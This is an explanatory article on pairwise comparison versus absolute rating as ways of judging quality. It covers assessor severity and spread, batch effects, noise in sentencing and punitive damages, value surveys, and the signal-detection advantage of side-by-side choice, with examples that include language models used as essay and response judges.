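# Pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings as ways of eliciting judgements of quality

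## Formats for judging quality, and how assessors' scales differ

Pairwise comparison and absolute rating are two ways to find out how good something is. In an absolute rating, the assessor (a teacher, a peer reviewer, a customer, a language model) looks at one item and gives it a number or a category. In a pairwise comparison, the assessor looks at two items and says only which is better. Schools use these methods to mark essays. Journals and funding bodies use them to choose papers and proposals, firms to test products, and AI developers to learn which of two answers people prefer.

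Scores are easy to average and to compare with a pass mark, but one assessor's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. The usual suggestion is to use pairwise comparisons instead, on the grounds that choosing between two items involves no scale. Scores can go wrong in several ways, and whether comparisons fix the problem depends on which of these has occurred.

### Five formats

Suppose a teacher has four essays, A, B, C and D. A *numerical rating* gives one essay a number, such as 7 out of 10 for B. Researchers also call this a cardinal score or a pointwise judgement. A *category rating* puts the essay in a named class, such as "merit". The classes have an order but no fixed distances between them, and schools can easily overlook this when they average letter grades.

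A *pairwise comparison* states only that A is better than B. A *ranking* puts three or more items in order. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone pointed out that a person ranking a set may look at any item as often as they like and revise the result, which someone judging one pair at a time cannot do. In a *best–worst choice*, the assessor picks only the best and the worst of a small set. If the assessor picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairs and leave only B against C open.

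Assessors who give numerical or category ratings judge each essay against a standard outside the set being assessed. Pairwise comparisons, rankings and best–worst choices only show how the essays compare with each other, so if every essay improved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

### Where the formats come from

Category ratings were in use by 1785, when Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, sorted students into four classes with Latin names, from *optimi* to *pejores*. Examiners at Cambridge were already grading oral examinations, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Origin of Grades in American Schools* (2024).

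There is little evidence for the usual story that William Farish, a Cambridge examiner, invented numerical marking in 1792. With the help of work by the historian Christopher Stray, Cormier traced the story back through a chain of books to a single source that mentions marks, Farish's obituary of 1837. The reason for marking is clearer. According to Stray's account of the period, which Musgrave summarises in *when tests changed*, Cambridge wanted to rank its students more finely, and written papers with marks allowed it to.

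So the numbers were used to produce an order of merit from the start, and direct comparison continued alongside them for a while. In 1802 a candidate could still challenge anyone placed above him to a further examination to decide which of them was better. People could also agree on the order but disagree about the size of the gaps. William Gooch, who came second in 1791, accepted that his rival Peacock deserved first place, but he resented an examiner's report that the margin had been 5 to 4, when the two candidates put it at less than 20 to 19.

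Pairwise comparison became a method of measurement in 1927, when Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, with a formula for turning proportions of choices into distances on a scale. He supposed that each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, produces a reaction in the observer, and that if one specimen seems better than another, the two reactions differ, "at least on this occasion". The qualification matters because the same observer may choose the other specimen another time.

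### What an assessor reports

A simple model keeps the different errors apart. Each item i has a latent quality q_i, which nobody observes. Assessor j perceives that quality with some error, e_ij, and then turns the perception into a score by a personal rule, f_j:

score = f_j(q_i + e_ij)

The rule f_j can be any increasing function, so an item that seems better gets a higher score, although two items that seem slightly different may get the same score on a scale with few steps. Differences in f_j between assessors are called *miscalibration*.

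Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, model reviewers as using the same scale differently, and give two examples on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, a lenient reviewer scores every paper between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one scores every paper between 0 and 0.4, so the lenient reviewer's lowest score is higher than the strict reviewer's highest. In the second, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9, so a difference of 0.1 in the moderate reviewer's scores is equivalent to a difference of 0.8 in the extreme reviewer's.

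Much of the literature assumes that f_j is a straight line. The score is then

score = a_j + b_j(q_i + e_ij)

Here a_j represents *severity*, and a lower a_j reduces every score by the same amount. The multiplier b_j represents *spread*, which is how much of the scale the assessor uses to express a given difference in quality. With b_j = 0.5, two items that differ by four points in quality receive scores two points apart.

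Differences in the spread of assessors' scores can distort results even when their average severity is almost the same. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared language models with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.12 points above the workers on a nine-point scale. But its scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation 0.83 times that of the workers, and many were close to the threshold for an acceptable response. The share of responses it rated acceptable was 17.3 percentage points higher than the workers' share.

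The error e_ij has two parts. *Pattern disagreement* is the stable part. For example, one marker values a bold argument, another values clean prose, and each would favour the same essays again next week. *Occasion noise* is the part that changes when the same assessor judges the same item again. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised a similar division and calls differences in severity "level noise". strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the book's examples: judges whose average sentences for bank robbery differ (level), underwriters who price a particular policy differently (pattern), and a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion).

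Placing e_ij inside f_j assumes that an assessor's scores always follow the assessor's own impressions. It also assumes that a wide spread of scores stretches the errors along with the differences in quality, so an assessor who uses the whole scale is neither more nor less accurate than one who stays near the middle. In an extension of their model, Wang and Shah add the noise after applying f_j, which suits slips in writing down the number. This noise hurts an assessor with a narrow spread more, since a slip of one point can outweigh a large difference in quality.

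### How large the differences are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured most of these quantities on one set of essays. Twelve language models each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, three times over, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Because every model read every essay, Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the scores among its sources:

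| Source of variance | Share | Nearest term in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their set topics | 60.2% | quality |
| Differences between assessors' averages | 16.7% | severity |
| Assessor-by-essay differences | 14.3% | pattern disagreement and spread |
| Assessor-by-topic differences | 1.0% | pattern disagreement and spread |
| Repeated scoring of the same essay | 7.8% | occasion noise |

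The division of variance does not fully match the model, because it is additive and has no separate term for how widely an assessor spreads scores. A model that compresses the scale when rating essays is relatively generous to weak ones and harsh to strong ones. This effect is included in the assessor-by-essay differences, together with real differences of taste.

The models seemed to compress the scale, on average scoring the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact of error in the human marks, because some essays reach the bottom fifth through bad luck and any second judgement of them will tend to be higher. To test for this, Sunkavalli took English essays that two trained people had marked independently, sorted them by the first person's mark and compared the models' scores with the second person's.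 Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. An assessor's spread therefore seems to vary with the kind of material being marked.

Severity was easier to see. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below, a range of 219 points. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation cannot measure severity, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

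Trained human markers differed far less than the models did. On the four English sets, the two markers' averages differed by at most about 1 per cent of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven models have more room for extremes than two people, but Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations and still found the models 8 to 15 times as dispersed. The two markers had training and a common guide, so their closeness is poor evidence about conference reviewers or managers who have neither.

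Managers' ratings contain much more error, if Sibony is right. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, he said that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects actual performance, and he attributed the rest to the three kinds of noise. Two managers rating a year of someone's work have seen different things, whereas Sunkavalli's models were all given the same pages. There is no reason to expect the same split between quality and error in such different tasks.

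### Different scales or different opinions

Miscalibration and disagreement about merit look alike in a single score. If an essay gets 5 from one marker and 7 from another, the first marker may be more severe or may think less of the essay. We can tell these causes apart when both markers read several of the same essays. If they put the essays in the same order, different rules f_j are enough to explain the gap. If the orders differ, the cause lies in e_ij, and only a second reading by the same people can show how much of it is stable taste and how much varies from day to day. When the markers have read different batches, the scores alone cannot show whether a low average comes from a severe marker or a weak batch.

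*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) is about testing language models against human ratings. Its model separates differences in how raters interpret an item from rating errors and from the effect of having to pick one option. It assumes the same error rates for every rater, so it can only represent a habitually harsh rater as someone who interprets the items differently. The formula above represents harshness separately, in f_j.

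Miscalibration need not mean that anybody is wrong. A marker who gives 5 where colleagues give 7 may hold a higher standard for a 7, and there may be good arguments for that standard. The trouble begins when someone puts the two numbers in one list. (Calibration of probabilities, the question of whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, is a different matter.)

### Reliability and validity

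*Reliability* is the degree to which a second round of judging would reproduce the results of the first. *Validity* is the degree to which the results reflect the quality that the judging is meant to measure. In the model, high reliability is compatible with low validity because averaging reduces only some kinds of error. Averaging many scores by one assessor reduces occasion noise but not severity, spread or pattern disagreement. Averaging over many assessors also reduces the effect of individual tastes, but not an error that they all share. If neat handwriting sways every marker, its effect becomes part of the estimate of q, and further marking won't remove it.

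Sunkavalli's language models are a clear case of the first kind. Nine of the twelve met a conventional standard of reproducibility, a coefficient of at least 0.80, with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. But when Sunkavalli measured accuracy against a trained human marker, the best model was less accurate than a second human on three of the four English sets.

Validity also depends on what the scores are for. Lyu and Thompson imagine five AI-written summaries of legal cases, rated on a scale where 7 means usable without edits and 9 is the top score. A worker who has done paralegal work scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A language model puts them in the same order but scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model has perfect *ordinal* validity because its order matches the worker's, but it lacks *cardinal* validity, which is agreement on how good each item is. The worker would accept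 three of the summaries, while the model would accept none.

The example is invented, but the arithmetic is general. Multiplying an assessor's scores by any positive number and adding any constant can move the average anywhere without changing the order. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 set-ups of language models as judges. Of these, 25 agreed with the workers on the better of two responses at least 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The share of responses rated acceptable ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent across the 33 set-ups, compared with 61.1 per cent for the workers. The agreement on order was modest, so differences in scale do not explain all of the disagreement with the workers. Still, nobody could have predicted the acceptance rates from the pairwise agreement.

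### Four essays and two markers

A small example shows how miscalibration affects a ranked list. Essays A, B, C and D have true qualities 8, 6, 5 and 3. Two markers, Ana and Ben, perceive quality perfectly, with no differences of taste and no bad days, so e_ij is always zero. They differ only in f_j. Ana reports a true quality q as q + 1, and Ben reports it as 0.5q + 1. Ana reads C and D, and Ben reads A and B.

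| Essay | True quality | Marker | Score | True place | Place by raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Ben | 5 | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 6 | Ben | 4 | 2nd | joint 3rd |
| C | 5 | Ana | 6 | 3rd | 1st |
| D | 3 | Ana | 4 | 4th | joint 3rd |

Both markers have a_j = 1, which means only that they would give the same score to an essay of quality zero, and no essay has that quality. At 5.5, the average quality of the four essays, Ana would give 6.5 and Ben 3.75, so a head examiner would call Ben the harsher marker by 2.75 points. This gap comes entirely from Ben's narrower spread and grows with the quality of the essay, so the best essay loses the most points if Ben marks it.

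Ben and Ana each put the two essays they marked in the right order, with A above B and C above D. All the mistakes are in pairs where the essays had different markers. B ties with D, which is three points worse. C, which Ana gave a 6, comes first in the list, above both of Ben's essays, though it is only the third best of the four.

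## What comparing cancels, what it leaves and what it adds

Ana and Ben each ordered their own two essays correctly. Assessors who perceive quality perfectly will always do this, whatever scale they use, and the proof takes two lines.

### Why severity and spread drop out

Suppose assessor j scores two items, i and h. Item i gets the higher score when

f_j(q_i + e_ij) > f_j(q_h + e_hj)

Since f_j is an increasing function, this is true exactly when

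q_i + e_ij > q_h + e_hj

The comparison no longer depends on the rule f_j, so severity and spread, which are both properties of f_j, don't affect which item comes first. Ben turns A's quality of 8 and B's quality of 6 into scores of 5 and 4. If he took three points off every score, or squared them all, A would still come first.

The proof holds only if the marker applies the same rule to both essays. A marker who grows stricter during an afternoon applies one rule to the first essay and another to the last, and turning the scores into an order afterwards does not remove the drift. Judging the two essays together removes it, or at least leaves it little time to build up. A coarse scale causes a different problem. If Ben had only three grades and gave both essays a merit, his grades would not show which essay he preferred, and somebody would have to ask him.

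### What survives a comparison

The errors e_ij and e_hj remain in the second line. Suppose Ben overrates plain prose, and B, which is really a 6, seems to him an 8.5. He now puts B above A, and no choice of scale could hide or remove this pattern disagreement. A marker who is harsh on poems and lenient on stories has the same kind of fault. It may look like severity, but it can change the order when a poem is compared with a story.

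Comparing also leaves occasion noise in place. Suppose the errors it causes are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ_e. When one assessor compares two items whose qualities differ by one point, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ_e√2. If σ_e = 0.8, the assessor picks the worse item 19 per cent of the time. If two assessors instead score one item each, and their severities vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, the worse item gets the higher score 24 per cent of the time. Removing severity completely therefore lowers the error rate by only five percentage points.

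Sunkavalli's language models give some idea of the benefit on real essays. Without the differences in severity, the essays would have accounted for 72 per cent of the variance instead of 60.

### The batch effect

Ben ranks A above B, and Ana ranks C above D. Anyone combining these rankings into a single list has to decide how Ben's first place compares with Ana's. If the two count as equal, A ties with C and B ties with D, although C and D are each three points worse than the essay they tie with. C also finishes above B, even though Ben had the two best essays, because the rankings don't include that information.

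Subtracting each marker's average score from their marks does no better. Ben's marks become +0.5 and −0.5 and Ana's become +1 and −1, so C comes first again.

A third assessor, Eva, can repair the list with one judgement, by comparing B with C and preferring B. Since A beats B and C beats D, the full order is A, B, C, D. Her choice of pair was lucky, because comparing A with D would have shown only that A is better and left three pairs undecided. If Ben had marked A and C while Ana marked B and D, Eva would have needed three comparisons. Even perfect comparisons settle an order only when someone has compared every pair of neighbours in it, and nobody knows in advance which items are neighbours.

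So comparison needs links between batches. If each assessor judges only one item, there are no links. Wang and Shah point out that the rankings are then empty, so anyone who relies on them can only guess. They also prove that the scores still contain a little information, even if every assessor's scale is arbitrary.

A large conference can check how well its papers and reviewers are linked before reviewing starts. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, describe how to do this for a machine-learning conference with 2,425 submissions and 3,242 active reviewers. They drew one network with lines between reviewers who shared a paper, and another with lines between papers that shared a reviewer. They then searched both networks for groups with few lines to the rest. Even if the reviewers in such a group agree perfectly on the order of their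 own papers, their judgements provide little information about how those papers compare with papers outside it.

Absolute ratings can also show the batch effect, because assessors may compare items without being asked to. *Punishing on a Curve* (2017), an article on criminal courts, argues that judges rank the blameworthiness of each case against the other cases they see. Where one division of a court hears only the lesser offences, its sentences for misdemeanours sometimes exceed felony sentences for similar conduct. Rural and suburban courts also tend to be harsher than courts in large cities. If the argument is right, a sentence in months, though an absolute rating, partly reflects how blameworthy the case is relative to the judge's other cases.

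### When it pays to ignore the level of the scores

Whether to trust raw scores or only each item's standing within its batch depends on which varies more, the assessors or the batches. To see how, let everyone have the same spread, b_j = 1, so that severity is the only miscalibration. The score is then a_j + q_i + e_ij. Measure quality and severity from their overall averages. As an estimate of q_i, the raw score is wrong by a_j + e_ij, and its error variance is

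σ_a² + σ_e²

where σ_a² is the variance of severity between assessors.

Now subtract from each score the mean of its batch. This *centred* score shows only how far the item stands above or below the others that the same assessor judged. The subtraction removes a_j completely, since a_j is in every score and therefore in the mean. Unfortunately the mean also contains the real quality of the batch, and that goes too. Some batches are better than others for a systematic reason, such as one school sending stronger essays than another, and τ² is the variance due to this. Even without such a reason, a batch of k items may be good or bad by luck. If σ_w² is the variance of quality within batches, luck contributes σ_w²/k. There is a small gain as well, because the subtraction takes away the average error of the batch and leaves σ_e²(1 − 1/k). The error variance of a centred score is therefore

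τ² + σ_w²/k + σ_e²(1 − 1/k)

Comparing the two expressions, centring wins when

σ_a² > τ² + (σ_w² − σ_e²)/k

With σ_w = 1, σ_e = 0.8 and batches of four, the last term is (1 − 0.64)/4, or 0.09. If items are assigned at random, τ is zero and centring is better once σ_a exceeds 0.3. If the batches differ systematically, with τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.34 and σ_a must exceed about 0.58. The table gives the threshold for other batch sizes.

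| Items per batch | Threshold for σ_a, random batches | Threshold for σ_a, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Very many | close to 0 | 0.50 |

Larger batches reduce the effect of luck, so with random allocation even mild differences in severity soon become worth removing. But larger batches don't reduce τ, so an organiser who sends each assessor items of one kind, as conferences do when they match reviewers to their research area, can't compensate by sending more items.

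It is hard to know which side of the threshold one is on, because scores from separate batches don't show whether a marker is severe or a batch is weak. Random allocation solves this by making τ zero. Overlapping batches also solve it, and they allow the scores to be adjusted statistically. The adjusted scores may be better than either raw or centred ones.

A ranking discards more than centring does, because it also discards spacing. If an assessor scores four essays 9, 5, 4.9 and 4.8, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outstanding essay is now as far above the second as the second is above the third. When all assessors have the same spread, discarding spacing only loses information, and the thresholds above are too favourable to ranks. When spreads differ, it can help. The true gap was two points in both Ana's pair and Ben's, but Ana's scores showed a gap of two and Ben's a gap of one,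 which is why the centred scores put C above A. Ranking at least made the two gaps equal.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise in practice

In the terms of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021), a comparison by one assessor removes level noise but leaves pattern noise, which the book divides into stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Pattern noise squared is the sum of the squares of these two parts. According to the book, stable pattern noise is often the largest source of disagreement. If so, comparing items can't remove most of the disagreement.

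The best-known example in *Noise* comes from sentencing. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) surveyed American federal judges about hypothetical cases. According to an essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, quoted on the law blog Simple Justice in *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), 208 judges read the same 16 short descriptions, which varied the offence (robbery or fraud, violent or not) and the defendant (young or old, first offender or not). The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average. That difference includes all the kinds of noise.

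Hypothetical cases may also exaggerate the disagreement. Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to hypothetical cases, and calls their answers "cheap talk". Careless answers would appear in the figures as occasion noise.

Real caseloads avoid that objection, although they can measure only severity. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average prison sentences of judges who had received comparable sets of cases. In 1986–87, two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. After the introduction of federal sentencing guidelines, the difference fell to about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The 17 per cent is not comparable with the three and a half years, because averaging over a caseload removes most of the disagreement about individual defendants.

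*“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021), a review of the book, describes an older way of separating the stable part of a person's judgement from the rest. One assessor judges many cases, each described by the same list of features, and the researcher fits a formula that predicts the judgements from the features. The formula's predictions represent the assessor's policy. The differences between those predictions and the actual judgements are mostly inconsistency, though they may include the effects of stable habits too complicated for the formula.

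In 1976 Roose and Doherty did this with 16 managers of insurance agencies, who judged profiles of 66 features each, made from 200 of the company's files. The correlation between formula and judgement ranged from 0.45 for the least predictable manager to 0.70 for the most predictable, when checked on files not used to fit the formula. The formula explained between a fifth and a half of the variance in a manager's judgements.

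Inconsistency of this size severely limits agreement. In the approximation that Doherty and colleagues use, the correlation between two assessors is the similarity of their policies multiplied by the consistency of each. Two managers with identical policies would correlate at only 0.49 if each had a consistency of 0.70, and at 0.20 if each had a consistency of 0.45. Differences in severity and spread do not affect a correlation, so using comparisons to remove them would not help these managers agree. Averaging did help, as the mean of all 16 managers' judgements had a consistency of 0.74, higher than any one manager's.

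Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part noise. An assessor's policy reflects goals, training and experience, and a difference between two policies is often an honest difference of opinion. The researchers would rather show assessors their own policies and let them discuss the difference. This seems right for many judgements of quality. A prize jury that wants one winner has to settle the disagreement, but it may not want a method that hides it.

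### Punitive damages in dollars and in ranks

The clearest demonstration of what ranking can remove is an experiment on punitive damages, which American juries can add to compensation to punish a defendant. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) suspected that jurors agree about how bad the conduct was but disagree about how many dollars to award for it.

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes a study of 899 people recruited from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid $35 each. Everyone read ten stories in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. The stories came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the firm and sometimes the severity of the harm, and each person saw one version of each story. In every story, the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous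 the firm's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the firm deserved to be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The third group named a sum in dollars.

The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody told the respondents what sum would suit a moderately bad case. Psychologists create the same situation when they ask people to give numbers to sounds without a reference sound, or *modulus*. One listener may call a sound 200 and another 10. If the first then gives a louder sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25. The two agree on the ratio, but their numbers differ by a factor of twenty. In the straight-line model, they have different values of b_j, and a_j is zero for both.

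Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade later reported how much of the variance in the responses came from differences between the cases, both for the raw responses and after replacing each person's responses with ranks. They reported the same two measures for an earlier study by Kahneman and Ritov, in which people judged public problems, many of them environmental.

| Response | Share of variance from the items, raw | Share after ranking |
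|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages: outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punitive damages: punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages: dollars | 6% | 51% |
| Public problems: support | 8% | 26% |
| Public problems: importance | 16% | 28% |
| Public problems: satisfaction from contributing | 12% | 26% |
| Public problems: willingness to pay, in dollars | 4% | 23% |

The rise from 6 to 51 per cent is large, and it brought the dollar awards close to the punishment ratings. Some rise was inevitable, because ranking gives everyone the same average and so removes the variance between people. But if the awards had been entirely arbitrary, the ranks would have shown little agreement either. The conditions were also ideal for ranking. Everyone judged versions of the same ten stories, so the batches differed too little to produce a batch effect.

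Taking the logarithm of each award achieved most of the same improvement as ranking, raising the share from 6 to 42 per cent. Logarithms preserve each person's general severity but reduce the influence of a few very large sums. In the study of public problems, however, logarithms raised the share for willingness to pay only from 4 to 8 per cent, while ranks raised it to 23 per cent.

Even after ranking, about half of the variance in the dollar awards had nothing to do with the case. For the public problems the figure was about three quarters. People had different priorities or answered inconsistently, and ranking can't fix either. The results of the two studies may differ partly because the legal cases varied a great deal. The average punishment rating for the 28 versions ran from about 0.5 to above 5 on the six-point scale, and people find it easier to agree on an order when the items are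 far apart.

Groups agreed with one another much more than individuals did. When Sunstein and colleagues averaged the punishment ratings by sex, ethnicity, income, education and age, the groups ordered the cases almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.99. Individuals can still disagree a great deal when group averages match this closely, because averaging over many people removes individual tastes.

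Women gave more severe ratings than men, by 0.52 points on outrage and 0.37 on punishment, although both groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. Ranking would remove this difference, but it is less clear that it should, because women may simply have believed that the firms deserved more punishment.

The experiment also shows how ranking fails when each assessor has only one item. Sunstein and colleagues drew imaginary juries of 12 at random, one for each of the 28 versions, and took each jury's median response as its verdict. They repeated the draw many times and correlated the sets of verdicts. The correlation was 0.89 for punishment and 0.87 for outrage, but only 0.42 for dollars, rising to 0.80 with juries of 30. Kahneman and colleagues describe the 0.42 as a rank correlation, so the dollar awards agreed poorly even when only their order counted. Ranking one person's ten awards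 removes that person's scale, but ranking 28 awards from 28 different juries leaves all the differences between the juries in place.

A court needs a sum of money, and a ranking doesn't supply one. Sunstein and colleagues instead let each imaginary jury rate punishment from 0 to 6 and converted the rating into dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample. In 25 of the 28 cases, the result was closer to the typical award of all respondents than the juries' own dollar awards were.

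Real juries may be less erratic than these figures suggest. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) reports that the compensatory award is the main thing that explains a real punitive award, and rejects the concern about unpredictability. The experiment held compensation at $200,000 in every case, so respondents could not use it to tell the cases apart. Exxon, which was then fighting a punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research, though its authors say that the company bears no responsibility for the analysis. These points weaken the case for applying the experiment's results to real courts, but they don't affect the finding that ranking made the dollar answers agree far better.

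### Ratings and rankings in surveys of values

In the legal experiment, the researchers converted scores into ranks after collecting them. Survey researchers have also asked people for rankings directly, which can reveal distinctions that ratings miss.

*The Measurement of Values for Children* describes a suitable test in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. The survey listed 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. Each respondent received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random. Two versions, which differed only in whether they said "he" or "a child", asked people to choose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The third version asked people to rate each quality separately on a five-point scale of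 importance.

Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that rankings and ratings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but gave different results for how individuals differ. Earlier research with rankings had found a contrast between parents who value self-direction and parents who value conformity, and the ratings did not show the same pattern.

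One explanation is that some people avoid a hard choice by rating everything as highly desirable. If only some respondents do this, ratings of all the qualities will correlate positively, and a trade-off between obedience and independence becomes hard to see. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, tested this idea on 466 adults from the same survey. When they left out people who rated all the qualities nearly the same, the ratings gave results similar to those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method for measuring values.

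The result identifies the people responsible for the gap, but it does not prove that their ratings were wrong. A parent who rates honesty and good manners as equally important may be avoiding effort, or may mean it. A ranking forces both kinds of parent to choose, and the second kind may choose almost at random.

Ranking also adds a pattern that doesn't come from respondents' views. *The Measurement of Values for Children* gives the best quality a score of 5, the other two favourites 4, the seven in the middle 3, the next two 2 and the last one 1. The 13 scores therefore add up to 39 for every respondent, so someone who cares intensely about all the qualities gets the same total as someone who cares about none. If one quality moves up, another has to move down, so the scores correlate negatively on average whatever parents believe. Standard factor analysis can make this look like a real opposition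 between values, and researchers had to develop special versions for ranked data.

Earlier studies comparing rankings and ratings, mostly using a different list of values, had found neither clearly better. Rankings were slightly more stable when the same people answered again. Ratings predicted other things about the respondents somewhat better, and by one estimate they took a third as long as rankings.

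## How judgement changes when items are seen side by side

In the model score = f_j(q_i + e_ij), assessor j makes the same error about essay i whether the essay is alone or next to another one, but real assessors may not. Experiments have found that seeing two essays together can sharpen assessors' judgement, which would be a reason to compare even if everyone used the scale in the same way. Experiments have also found that it can draw their attention to different features, in which case comparisons and scores would not measure quite the same thing.

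### Identifying one item at a time

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can easily tell which of two tones is higher, but make many mistakes when they hear one tone from a set of ten and have to say which it was. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists the limits that researchers have found for different kinds of stimulus, measured in bits. Identifying two equally likely tones without error takes one bit, four tones two bits and eight tones three. People reach at most about 2.3 bits for the pitch of a tone, 1.7 for the saltiness of a solution and 1.5 for the strength of a smell. That is equivalent to naming five pitches, or three strengths of salt or smell, without error. They do better with colours, at 3.1 to 3.5 bits, and one study of the angle of a line found 4.5.

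Making the differences between items larger hardly helps people identify them. Brown, Neath and Chater spread a set of tones over a range of 363 to 652 hertz instead of 420 to 563, and people identified them no better. Two neighbouring items that people almost never confuse when they are the only two become hard to identify in a larger set. In most studies, long practice improves identification only slightly.

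Answers also depend on what came before. People respond as if the present item were closer to the previous one than it is, and they lean slightly away from items further back. When Ward and Lockhead left out the stimuli so that people could only guess, the guesses still leaned towards the answer the experimenters had just given as correct. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong effects of the same kind when people only had to sort items into categories.

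Stewart and his co-authors explain all this by supposing that people have no lasting memory of absolute levels, and instead notice how far the present item is from the previous one and adjust their previous answer by that amount. If they are right, an absolute rating is really a comparison with the item before it. In 1984, Laming had already dropped the usual assumption that people store absolute levels. The effects of order are real, but this explanation of them is disputed. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people are more accurate after a large jump, which they said the theory could not explain. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that it does predict an improvement, though a smaller one than people show. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two more experiments that count against the theory.

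These experiments suggest that a 20-point scale for a single criterion, such as clarity, may have more steps than anyone can use. They don't show that a marker can use only five grades, because their stimuli vary in only one respect and an essay varies in many. The experiments also suggest that an essay's mark can depend on the essay marked before it. Giving each marker the essays in a different random order stops this effect from favouring the same essays with every marker.

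### Arbitrary levels and orderly differences

Something similar happens with prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. The number changed the level of the prices but not their order, since nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

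In the model, an arbitrary starting point of this kind changes f_j but not the perceived quality. Two assessors could therefore differ in severity just because they began with different essays, and comparing essays in pairs would remove that difference. The jurors who named dollar awards without a reference sum were in much the same position as the students.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker anchoring in similar experiments. A price has no upper limit, while a 0 to 10 scale that describes each level leaves less room for an arbitrary starting point. The students also priced all the products in one sitting, so they could keep their prices consistent. If each person saw only one product, their combined prices might not put the products in the same order.

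### What a choice between two items gains

Signal detection theory gives a more exact reason to prefer comparisons. An assessor who must accept or reject a single item needs a *criterion*, the level at which an item is good enough. Assessors set this level privately, and it distorts simple measures of accuracy. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16 per cent of the new ones. For the other, the figures are 98 and 50 per cent. The first person is right more often, by 84 per cent to 74, but the second has an equally good memory and says "old" more readily.

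The theory measures the ability to tell two kinds of item apart by d′, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, defines as the difference between their average strengths divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Both people in the example have a d′ of 2. Now suppose an assessor sees one essay, equally likely to be good or weak, and has to say which it is. If the criterion is halfway between the two averages, the chance of being right is

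Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. If the assessor instead sees a good essay and a weak one together and picks the better, the difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The chance of being right becomes

Φ(d′/√2)

Accuracy depends on d′/√2 when judges choose between two items side by side and on d′/2 when they judge one item at a time, where d′ measures how easily the items can be told apart. The side-by-side choice is therefore more sensitive by a factor of √2, and it doesn't require judges to set a criterion. Accuracy rises from 69 to 76 per cent when d′ is 1, and from 84 to 92 per cent when d′ is 2.

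The assessor does better because there are two essays to go on instead of one, and nothing in the derivation makes either impression more accurate. If the assessor scored both essays on a fine scale, using the same rule for each, the better essay would get the higher score exactly as often as it is chosen in the comparison. The factor of √2 is therefore a reason to avoid accept-or-reject judgements, but not scores. Choices also have a drawback, because half of all pure guesses are right. According to *Are you sure?*, a study of vision testing, researchers need about twice as many trials with forced choices as with yes-or-no answers.

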